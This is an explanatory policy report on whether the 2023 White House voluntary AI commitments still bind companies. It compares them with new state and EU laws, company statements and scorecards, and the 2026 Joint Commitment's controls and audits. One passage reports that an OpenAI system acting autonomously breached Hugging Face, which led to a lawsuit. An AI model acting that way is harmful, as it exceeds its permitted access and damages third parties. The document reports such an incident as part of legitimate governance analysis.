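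The laws require developers to report critical safety incidents to a government office, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. None of the three states requires companies to warn one another, which was half of the 2023 information-sharing pledge.

No law in the table requires a bug bounty, research on societal risks or work on problems such as cancer. SB 53 does include plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support beneficial AI, but the state, not the companies, is responsible for planning it.

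### The labelling laws

California's AI Transparency Act closely resembles the fifth pledge, which covers watermarks, provenance data and detection tools. The act requires providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free public detection tool. Both the act and the pledge exempt text from labelling.

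The law covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a separate violation. The statute and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) give 2 August 2026 as the start date, but a press release from the bill's sponsor, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026), gives 1 August. Further duties start in January 2027 for large online platforms and sites that host downloadable models, and in January 2028 for makers of cameras and phones.

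In the same press release, the chairs of a European working group said the EU's rules on marking AI-made content would take effect on 2 August 2026. Those rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act and, unlike the pledge, cover text. Systems already on the market may have until February 2027 to comply, under an extension the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

### Which models and companies remain covered

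How much the five model-specific pledges still require depends on which wording a company signed and how one reads "current".

Suppose a company releases its best model yet in March and a cheaper, weaker one in June. If the July 2023 wording fixes the frontier at GPT-4 and its contemporaries, both models are almost certainly in scope and the limit excludes very little, since even cheap models now outperform GPT-4. If the frontier moves as new models are released, the March model is in scope only if it also outperforms every rival's. The September wording compares each model with the company's own best, so it covers the March model but not the June one.

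(The White House used the word "current" in September as well, so a company's best model of September 2023 could in theory be the fixed benchmark. But that text names no products, and a benchmark that moves with the company is the more natural reading.)

A company's commitments do not necessarily end when it has no model in scope. If the July wording is read as setting a moving threshold, a company that falls behind its rivals has no models it must red-team under the first pledge, but the duty applies again if it retakes the lead.

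The state laws instead apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties to publish a safety framework and report on risk assessments apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that learns to train better models with less computing power could release a new flagship below the 10^26 threshold, which the September wording would cover but the state laws would not.

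Some signatories may never reach the threshold. Wang and colleagues note that the White House asked for weight security even from companies that largely don't develop models. The new laws replace little or nothing that those companies promised, so it would be strange to treat their pledges as finished because OpenAI and Google now have legal duties.

### Has all of it ended, part of it, or none?

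The best argument that the whole pledge has ended is that the companies meant it to be temporary and binding law now exists. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all were reporting enough, so reporting had to become mandatory. New York's legislators repeated this finding almost word for word. Lawmakers are knowingly replacing a voluntary practice with a legal one, which is the situation the clause describes. Five of the eight pledges now have at least a partial legal counterpart, and the word "substantially" means the law need not cover everything in the pledge.

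On that view, the pledges ended by 2 August 2026 for a large developer operating in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The developer would still have to obey the laws, but it could close its bug bounty and stop reporting on bias without breaking its pledges. This reading requires a loose interpretation of "substantially", because three pledges have no counterpart in any of these laws, and the state laws omit bias, which comes up repeatedly in the 2023 text.

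A more moderate view is that each pledge ends when a law takes over its subject. This fits the purpose of the clause, which was to keep the promises in place until law replaced them, and it leaves no gap between pledge and law. The same company's promise on weight security would have ended in January 2026 at the latest, and its promise on labelling in August. Its promises on bounties, societal research and public problems would continue in full. Pledges that the law only partly covers would have to be split. In a model report, for example, the law would govern the section on catastrophic risk, while the pledge would still require a section on bias.

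A company can follow voluntary commitments and legal requirements at the same time. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, describes one framework for complying with SB 53 and another that remains the company's voluntary safety policy, even where it goes beyond the law. The difficulty is that the 2023 clause doesn't provide for the commitments to end one by one. Geography is also a problem, because an incident report to California's emergency office doesn't inform the federal government, although anyone can read a report that California requires a company to publish online.

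The remaining view is that the commitments are all still in force, because under the clause only a federal rule can end them. Companies made the pledges at the White House as a step towards federal action, and the governors who signed the state laws presented those laws as a response to the lack of it. Gavin Newsom of California referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" in his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Daily Herald reported that when JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. On this view, a company must keep all eight promises and obey every local law, but one security programme or model report can serve for both, which limits the extra work.

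The most convincing reading, as of December 2026, is that none of the commitments has ended. The drafters never wrote "federal", so state and European laws could count. But those laws don't cover three of the eight pledges, and the state laws also leave out most of the signatories' promises on bias. If the pledges end together, as the grammar suggests, these gaps keep all eight in effect.

Whether the commitments ended in part or not at all would matter most if a law stopped applying. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, companies that had treated their weight-security pledge as finished would have no remaining obligation in the US to secure model weights, whereas if the pledge had never ended, they would still be bound by their promise.

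## What have the signatories said and done about the 2023 pledges since January 2025?

No signatory appears to have renounced the 2023 White House commitments since Trump took office. Anthropic took them off its website in early 2025 and later put them back, and at least two other companies wrote approvingly of them in the first days of the new administration. It is harder to say how well the companies have kept their promises since then, because the most thorough study of their conduct covers only the period up to 31 December 2024, three weeks before the inauguration.

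A company can respond to a change of government by reaffirming a pledge, renouncing it, removing it from its website or saying nothing. Only a company that renounces a pledge tells the public directly that it considers the promise over, and whether it may decide that for itself is a separate question. Removal and silence are much weaker evidence of a company's position, because the 2023 text never required companies to display the commitments and, as Wang and colleagues point out, only the sixth pledge, on model reports, obliges them to publish what they do. Neither removing the text nor praising it shows whether a company is keeping the eight promises.

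### Anthropic's transparency page

By early March 2025 Anthropic had removed the commitments from its Transparency Hub, a web page about how it meets its voluntary commitments. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, reported the removal on X. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the group said the deleted material included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. The hub still listed a different Biden-era pledge, on image-based sexual abuse.

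Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the same thread that the removal was not a change in substance and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments."

There were reasons to doubt this. Six weeks earlier, Trump had ordered a review of what agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and he had attacked diversity programmes on his first day in office. Before the inauguration, Anthropic had also declined to comment when FedScoop asked whether it would stick to the commitments. But a company trying to distance itself from Biden would probably have deleted his other pledge too.

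Later versions of the page support Clark. The version dated 28 August 2025 lists the 2023 White House commitments among eight sets of voluntary commitments, so Anthropic had restored them within about six months. By then the page also mentioned the Pledge to America's Youth, a Trump White House initiative on AI education, so it included promises Anthropic had made under both presidents.

The exact date of the repair is unclear. An archived version with the same list of eight is headed 19 November 2024, but it mentions Anthropic's Economic Index, a research programme on AI's effects on work that the company launched in February 2025. Someone must have edited the page without changing the date, so this version could be from either just before the removal or after the repair.

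The version of 23 July 2026 doesn't show whether Anthropic has removed the 2023 White House commitments again. Most sections of the page end with a line of "related commitments", which names the pledges that the work in that section serves. These lines include the Seoul commitments, the pledge on image-based sexual abuse and two newer sets, from the Trusted Tech Alliance and from New Delhi, but not the 2023 commitments. The same lines in the two older versions also omit the 2023 commitments, although both versions include them in the list at the end. The August 2025 version of that list is the most recent firm evidence that the entry was there.

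In both older versions, the 2023 commitments were the only one of the eight sets without a label in the main text. Anthropic may have deleted every reference to them during the removal and then restored only the entry in the list, or the labels may never have existed. Readers could see that Anthropic had made the commitments, but the page didn't connect them to anything the company was doing.

The descriptions of the work are more informative, especially for the pledges on bug bounties, societal research and public problems. The new state and European laws on frontier models don't cover these three, so legal duties can't easily explain why a company would continue with them. In July 2026 Anthropic still ran bug bounties through HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with security researchers. The scope had shifted from "model safety issues" in the oldest version to flaws in classifiers,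 the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, in the newest. The company was still researching discriminatory outputs and had added political even-handedness, a subject closer to the Trump administration's concerns. Its public-benefit work now included a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and a fellowship programme with an initial $150 million. This is Anthropic's own account, and much of the work makes commercial sense with or without a pledge, but the account shows no sign of a retreat after the election.

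In other areas, legal requirements have started to replace the pledges. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to explore watermarking with industry and academia. By July 2026, it said it was "preparing for compliance with applicable laws" by their deadlines. The oldest version of the page has a heading on "insider threat safeguards", which the third pledge requires, but the newest version doesn't use the phrase. Anthropic now explains how it protects model weights in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other rules.

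### The pledge on image-based sexual abuse

The pledge that stayed on Anthropic's page also came from the Biden White House, but it covers only sexual images of people made or shared without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI dated it to September 2024 in an email answering questions from the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University. Wang and colleagues found that this pledge adopts some of the improvements they recommend to the 2023 text. They want commitments to have precise goals, to fit the kind of company that signs them, and to let the public check progress.

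After the January 2025 handover, Anthropic moved forward on one measure against abusive images but had not finished another by July 2026. In the two older versions of its page, the company was "in the process of adopting" ways to keep these images out of its training data. By July 2026 it was applying filters to some of its datasets. Anthropic already used hash-matching, which recognises known images by their digital fingerprints, to find images of child abuse. In all three versions, it wrote that it was implementing a similar tool for intimate images shared without consent.

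If Anthropic removed the 2023 text deliberately, the pledge's subject explains the removal better than its origin, since both pledges came from the same White House. Few politicians in either party object to fighting sexual abuse, but research on bias had become a partisan issue.

### What the other signatories said

Between the election and the inauguration, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Scale AI said it intended to follow through, Inflection said its commitments remained, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied in general terms without answering the question, and IBM also argued against mandatory third-party audits. Microsoft and Anthropic declined to comment, and FedScoop reported no answer from the remaining seven.

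The Brennan Center got fuller answers by writing to signatories in December 2024 to ask what they had done under each commitment. Its researchers had found no earlier progress reports for Inflection, Palantir or Stability AI. OpenAI, Google, Inflection and Palantir addressed each of the eight pledges, and OpenAI wrote of "fulfilling our voluntary commitments". But all four replied on 16 or 17 January 2025, while Biden was still president.

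Three replies arrived after Trump took office, and two of them dealt with the 2023 commitments. Stability AI reported "significant progress across many areas" on 21 January, though it had its answer ready the day before. Amazon wrote on 28 January, five days after Trump ordered the review of Biden's AI policies, that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". This was firmer than its statement to FedScoop before the inauguration and, apart from Clark's, is the clearest known reaffirmation by a signatory under the new administration. However, the companies had been asked about their progress, and a press office is unlikely to reply that its company has lost interest.

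The Brennan Center asked Microsoft about both the 2023 commitments and a separate 2024 accord on deceptive AI content in elections. Microsoft's reply of 22 January covered only the accord. The person who replied worked on election and information integrity and may have answered only the part that concerned his team, so the omission doesn't show that Microsoft had dropped the 2023 commitments.

The replies also show that the companies understood their promises differently. Palantir wrote that it was proud to have signed, but that most of the commitments were meant for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). Since building those is not its main business, it aimed to carry out the commitments' "spirit". It answered the red-teaming commitment with a paper on how to test and evaluate AI systems, and the bounty commitment with a programme it had started in 2019, four years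 before it signed.

Inflection was unusually frank about its unfinished work. A year and a half after signing, it said it was still "exploring ways" to involve independent experts in testing its models, had no formal watermarking system, and was still planning its regular public reports. The lack of watermarking is less serious than it looks, because the detailed text of the pledges covers only sound and images, which Inflection's models don't produce. Inflection was measuring itself against the broader wording of the White House fact sheet.

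Google exceeded the same pledge's requirements by extending SynthID, its watermarking tool, to text written by Gemini. It also counted signing the Seoul commitments, another set of promises, as progress on the second White House pledge, on sharing information. For the sixth pledge, it cited the model cards and technical reports it had published for its Gemini models. This was a few months before the dispute over its reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

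OpenAI and Stability gave details that outsiders could check. OpenAI reported that more than 70 external experts had helped assess the risks of its GPT-4o model and that its bug bounties ran from $200 to $20,000. It was also working with other members of the Frontier Model Forum on a confidential channel for AI companies to warn one another about dangerous capabilities, which is close to what the second pledge describes. Stability had started an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after it signed. It also attached provenance data to images and video made through its online service. This doesn't cover what people make on their own computers with downloaded Stability models, and the fifth pledge doesn't clearly allow that gap.

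### What the companies were doing before the handover

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024, so their study is a baseline for anything that happened under Trump. They drew 30 indicators from passages in the commitments, such as the promise of a programme to detect insider threats, with two to seven indicators for each pledge. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published material showed it met. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis.

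Two co-authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with the other co-authors. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. If two people who have studied the text closely disagree this often, companies and the public are likely to disagree as well.

The average score was about 53% (54% in the abstract). OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, having signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the July signatories' businesses better from the start, and Palantir's reply to the Brennan Center is consistent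 with that.

The table sets these scores beside what each company said about the commitments around the time of the handover.

| Signatory | Score, end of 2024 | Statements about the 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | General reply before the inauguration; progress on all eight pledges, 16 January 2025 |
| Anthropic | 80% | Declined to comment before the inauguration; removed the text by early March 2025, while saying it still followed it; listed it again by August 2025 |
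| Google | 77% | Progress on all eight pledges, 17 January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 73% | Declined to comment before the inauguration; reply of 22 January 2025 covered only the election accord |
| Amazon | 67% | General reply before the inauguration; still working "in line with" them, 28 January 2025 |
| Meta | 67% | No answer reported before the inauguration |
| IBM | 53% | General reply before the inauguration |
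| Adobe | 50% | No answer reported before the inauguration |
| Nvidia | 50% | Position unchanged, before the inauguration |
| Salesforce | 50% | Progress update in autumn 2024; general reply before the inauguration |
| Cohere | 43% | No answer reported before the inauguration |
| Inflection | 37% | Commitments remain, before the inauguration; progress on all eight pledges, some unfinished, 16 January 2025 |
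| Palantir | 37% | Following their "spirit", 17 January 2025 |
| Scale AI | 37% | Intends to follow through, before the inauguration |
| Stability AI | 37% | "Significant progress", 21 January 2025 |
| Apple | 13% | No answer reported before the inauguration |

(The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Companies' statements were a poor guide to their scores. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia gave FedScoop the firmest assurances, but none scored above 50%. Anthropic, which scored 80%, and Microsoft, which scored 73%, declined to comment. Five companies are too few to prove a pattern, but these two scores show that a company that declines to comment hasn't necessarily abandoned its pledge.

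Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, which is inconsistent with the individual companies' scores.) Anthropic was the only company to have published evidence of a programme against insider threats. Bug bounties and other rewards for outside researchers averaged 34%, with eight companies scoring zero. These low scores are more surprising, because companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, but a bounty needs publicity to attract many reports.

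Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but companies that make no images or audio got full marks automatically. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84%, and Apple scored zero. On information sharing, all sixteen companies got a point for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

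### What a score does and doesn't measure

A zero in the study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Inflection, for example, scored zero on weight security, but two weeks after the cut-off it told the Brennan Center that it encrypted its weights and let only staff who had passed additional background checks handle them. If so, it was probably meeting at least one of the three indicators for that pledge all along. Inflection could raise its score by publishing the same information on its website, without making its weights any safer.

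The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step towards meeting a commitment even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Careful readers can score the same kind of evidence differently. OpenAI told the Brennan Center that its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, discuss performance limitations that affect how people should use the models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no points for reporting either limitations or appropriate uses. A company in that position could sincerely believe it was keeping a pledge that its critics considered broken.

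A high score also doesn't prove that a company acted because of the pledge. Google described its commitments as building on work it had begun in 2014. OpenAI's list of achievements includes a grant programme on democratic input into AI that it announced in May 2023, two months before it signed. The policy expert Prem Trivedi told FedScoop that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing". Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories report on each commitment after six months, partly to show whether they have done anything they would not have done otherwise. Nobody required such reports in 2023, so it was unclear how much the pledges mattered even before the change of president.

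### Comparing the baseline with later conduct

The cleanest way to measure change since January 2025 would be to score the same companies again on the same 30 indicators. Another team could do this because Wang and colleagues released their search scripts and sources. Other scorecards are a poor substitute because their indicators differ, so a change in score would reflect the different indicators as much as any change in the company. For example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking whose first edition inspired Wang and colleagues' method, has 100 indicators, including some on the data and computing power used to build a model. The White House commitments don't require companies to disclose either, so a company could become more secretive about its training data and fall in the index's December 2025 edition while keeping all eight pledges.

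Even an exact repeat could not isolate the effect of the election, because Trump's victory affected all sixteen signatories at once and left no unaffected group to compare them with. Other changes would also affect the scores. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to weight security, the weakest area, so scores there should rise whatever the developers now think of their pledges. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, for example, would count as new evidence.

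New models cause a similar problem, because the study scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. A company that made only text models then automatically got full marks on watermarking. If it has since started generating images, it would have to earn those marks, so its score could fall even if it had become no less careful.

Some scores would probably have improved under Trump. Google DeepMind and Microsoft now have testing agreements with CAISI like those that earned OpenAI and Anthropic the point for sharing information with the government. By the study's standard, the number of signatories with that point should rise from two to four. The new agreements probably have much more to do with the administration's growing interest in testing models for national security risks than with the 2023 promise to share information.

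## Did the White House agreements of 2026 replace the 2023 commitments?

The 2026 agreements almost certainly did not replace the 2023 commitments. President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. It overlaps with only one of the eight 2023 White House commitments, the one on testing models, and a company can keep both pledges at once. Eleven of the sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments did not sign the Joint Commitment, so it can't have replaced their earlier pledges.

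### How the administration came to want a pledge

In 2025 the Trump administration attacked Biden's AI policy and dropped the effort to collect company pledges and follow up on them. But it objected mainly to regulation, and it soon began collecting voluntary pledges of its own, including the Pledge to America's Youth on AI education.

AI safety returned to the White House's agenda as a national security issue. On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its renegotiated testing agreements, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give government testers access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Access is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission to release a model.

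The June order did not change what companies promised in 2023, because a government invitation can't change a company's own pledge. It does make one of those promises easier to keep. In 2023 the companies agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments, and they can do so thoroughly by handing over a model weeks before release.

By September some of the pressure for more safety measures was coming from the industry itself. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) attributes the concern partly to many AI security incidents. An OpenAI system acting autonomously set off the latest push when it breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Some developers called for a slower pace, most loudly Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns,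 according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and a future signatory, began thinking about the accord the week before, at a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to a source who spoke to Gold (2026) for *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He pitched the accord at the dinner and then drafted it, according to the reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg himself credited the leaders collectively, saying they had drafted a list of principles, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. On either account, the industry had a larger part in the drafting than in 2023, when the White House coordinated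 the process.

Trump met the executives over lunch on 29 September and posted the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, that night. The signers were Trump, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Earlier that day Trump had promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". The accord is consistent with that promise because it leaves the companies to police themselves.

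### The four steps

The text begins with a belief: "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out four layers of controls and audits, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". (Alignment is how far a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend.) The company also makes sure its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
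2. An internal team, which checks that the controls are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. However, financial auditors work to standards that the audited company did not write. The accord did not come with a common standard for AI controls.

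This matters most for the third step. Outside experts would help test the models under the 2023 commitments, whereas the outsider in the Joint Commitment assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass that assessment if they worked as designed. The third step as worded doesn't require an auditor to test the models, though one might well do so, and the word "evaluator" suggests that the drafters had this in mind.

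The text leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Biden's White House had called the 2023 pledges a first step towards binding obligations. Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball, who describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete.

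Johnson called the accord a "statement of principles" and stressed that the commitments were voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it but is still stronger language than politicians usually use for voluntary pledges. If a public promise made at the White House morally binds a company, then Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are also bound by the promises they made there in July 2023. A change of president would not end that obligation unless the promises were made to the president personally.

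### The task force and its deadlines

At first it was unclear who would check on the companies. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He also promised that within days he would name someone to oversee the agreement. He expected the companies to police each other as well, because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong.

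By December the administration had a task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He met the six companies together with three vice chairs, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. On 3 December the White House published the deadlines that came out of the meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

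- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make the pledge much easier to check. Anyone can ask Nvidia on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, but nobody could say on a given day in 2024 that a company had not done enough research on societal risks.

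The deadlines apply more to setting up the system than to its results. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also a little odd, since the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they will presumably audit against. An auditor who arrives early could help a company write better standards, but would then be assessing controls it had helped design.

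The public may not learn much from the process either. The roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has to announce. Under the four steps, the auditors' findings go to a committee of the board, and neither the steps nor the December deadlines require the company to publish those findings.

### Supporters and critics

The accord's supporters like it partly because it isn't regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw it as a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI. In Londoño (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he called it "in many ways a positive step", although other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. He doesn't approve of every voluntary scheme, however. Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* reports that he criticized an unpublished voluntary framework for testing AI models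 because it wouldn't reassure anyone.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Amodei, who signed the accord, said that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

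Connor Martin made a more detailed criticism in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin argues that the safeguards are sensible but nothing compels the companies to adopt them, and that a pledge built on "believe" and "should" won't slow anyone down while companies gain more from racing ahead than from being careful. The point about wording is a good one. In 2023 the companies wrote that they "commit" and "agree", so the older text is firmer in form, although it is vaguer about what would count as enough. The December deadlines, which came two months after the criticism, partly answer it because the White House presented them as commitments by each company, but they don't change the incentives.

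Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach of relying on pledges. He argued that the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and changes to a race between developers that leaves the public to bear the consequences of their unsafe decisions. If Pascal is right, the 2023 commitments were also inadequate. His argument supports replacing both pledges with law, but it gives no reason to think that the 2026 agreements replaced the 2023 commitments.

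### The two pledges compared

| | 2023 White House commitments | Joint Commitment of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI) and President Trump |
| Subjects | Red-teaming, information sharing, security of model weights, bounties for finding flaws, content labelling, public model reports, research on societal risks, work on public problems | Internal controls on model capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check them, outside audits, oversight by a board committee |
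| Monitoring | No procedure | Internal teams, external auditors and board committees, with deadlines agreed with a White House task force |
| Reports to the public | One for each significant new model | None among the four steps; a roadmap for technical controls due by 31 December 2026 |
| Duration | Until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | No end date or closing event reported |
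| Enforcement | None in the text; a deception case by the Federal Trade Commission is possible | None announced; a deception case is possible in principle |

The Joint Commitment has better arrangements than the 2023 commitments for checking on companies, but it covers much less. Model testing is the only 2023 subject among its four steps. A company could carry out all four without labelling AI-made images, paying anyone who reports a flaw, or publishing anything about its new model.

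Some of the omissions are easy to understand. The administration had told NIST to remove references to diversity from its AI guidance, so a promise to research bias was unlikely. Content labelling matters less to a group worried about hacking and biological weapons, and California now requires it by law. The absence of weight security is more surprising, because the theft of a model is an obvious national security problem. The first step covers a model that breaks into other people's systems, but not a person who steals the model. The companies may have thought that state laws and their own interests already addressed this risk.

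Microsoft and Amazon were at the White House on 29 September but did not sign, as Stan reported. Huang told reporters that developers were "moving together as one", although two of the largest had just declined to join. Neither company was necessarily rejecting outside scrutiny, and Microsoft had agreed that May to let CAISI test its models. Many of the other 2023 signatories that were absent, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell products rather than compete to build the most powerful models, so an accord on frontier models would have been less relevant to their business.

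### Three tests for replacement

A later pledge could supersede an earlier one by stating that it does, by making the earlier one impossible to keep, or by taking over the same subject. American courts ask similar questions about statutes. In *Posadas v. National City Bank* (1936), the Supreme Court explained that a new act can repeal an old one without mentioning it if the two conflict irreconcilably, or if the new act covers the whole subject and Congress clearly intended it as a substitute. Courts are reluctant to find an implied repeal. Company pledges aren't statutes, but the same caution applies, because people who want to cancel a promise can usually say so.

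No passage that news organisations have quoted from the Joint Commitment refers to the 2023 commitments, and neither Trump nor the executives are reported to have described it as their replacement. If Zuckerberg did draft the accord, he probably knew about the 2023 commitments, since his company had signed them. He told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and was "a start", which sounds more like introducing the first of several promises than ending an earlier set. Rugaber and colleagues presented some of the steps as repetition, noting that the companies were already doing them in some form or had previously committed to do them.

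Nothing in either the 2023 or the 2026 pledge appears to force a company to break the other. OpenAI can hire an auditor and also run a bug bounty. Google can send reports to a board committee and publish a different report for its users. One outside firm could even do some of the work for both pledges by testing a model for biological risks and then assessing the company's controls.

The closest thing to a conflict between the 2023 commitments and the accord is political. A company that publishes research on racial bias in its models, as it promised in 2023, may annoy the administration whose accord it has just signed. That would make the promise harder to keep, particularly for a company with federal contracts, but not impossible. The accord's steps neither encourage nor discourage such research.

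Whether the 2026 accord replaced the 2023 commitments depends on how broadly one defines their subject. Both are voluntary promises about AI safety that leading companies made at the White House. Described that broadly, the 2026 accord is the newer and better supervised version, and a company's staff could understandably treat it as the one that applies.

Under so broad a description, the 2023 commitments would have ended long before Trump returned. AI companies normally add new pledges without withdrawing old ones. Nine of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had already signed the White House text, and nobody took their new safety pledge to other governments to cancel the old one. Two months later, the White House recruited Apple to the 2023 commitments. Anthropic's website has since listed eight sets of voluntary commitments.

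If the pledges are compared subject by subject, only the red-teaming commitment might have been replaced, and even that only in part. The phrase "areas like" means that the three dangers named in the first step are examples, so radiological weapons or models that copy themselves might also count. Bias fits less naturally in a list of security threats. At most, the five companies that signed both pledges could argue that the accord now governs how they test for catastrophic misuse. The other seven commitments would still apply to them, as would the promise to test for bias.

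If Congress turned the four steps into law, the duration clause would become relevant, but that law would cover only a small part of what the companies promised in 2023.

### What each company still owes

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both the 2023 and 2026 pledges, and both still apply to them. The practical danger is that the companies will neglect the older promises. A safety team that has to hire an auditor by 31 December and report its progress to a task force will probably do that work before turning to a 2023 promise that no official has mentioned for almost two years.

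The eleven companies that signed only the 2023 commitments still have the same commitments as before. Six other companies can't end Amazon's promise by making their own, and Microsoft's attendance at a lunch didn't withdraw its promise. These companies also haven't agreed to what the accord adds. If IBM has no board committee on AI safety at the end of January, it won't have broken any promise it made at the White House.

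xAI is the only company that signed the accord without having signed the 2023 commitments. It might seem to owe nothing on labelling, bounties or public reports, but xAI also signed the Seoul commitments, which repeat the eight White House items. It therefore made roughly the same promises through the British and South Korean governments.

For all six companies in the accord, the main legal risk from breaking it is probably a case about misleading the public, as with the 2023 pledges. Trump didn't encourage such a case. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission when he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors using AI. But he was talking about misuse of the models rather than broken promises, so the omission proves little. Private lawsuits don't need a pledge; the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach,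 for example, relies on a computer fraud statute.

### After this administration

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. No reported passage of the Joint Commitment covers what happens then, and the line about codifying the steps "over time" gives no date. The 2023 text at least named an event that would end its commitments.

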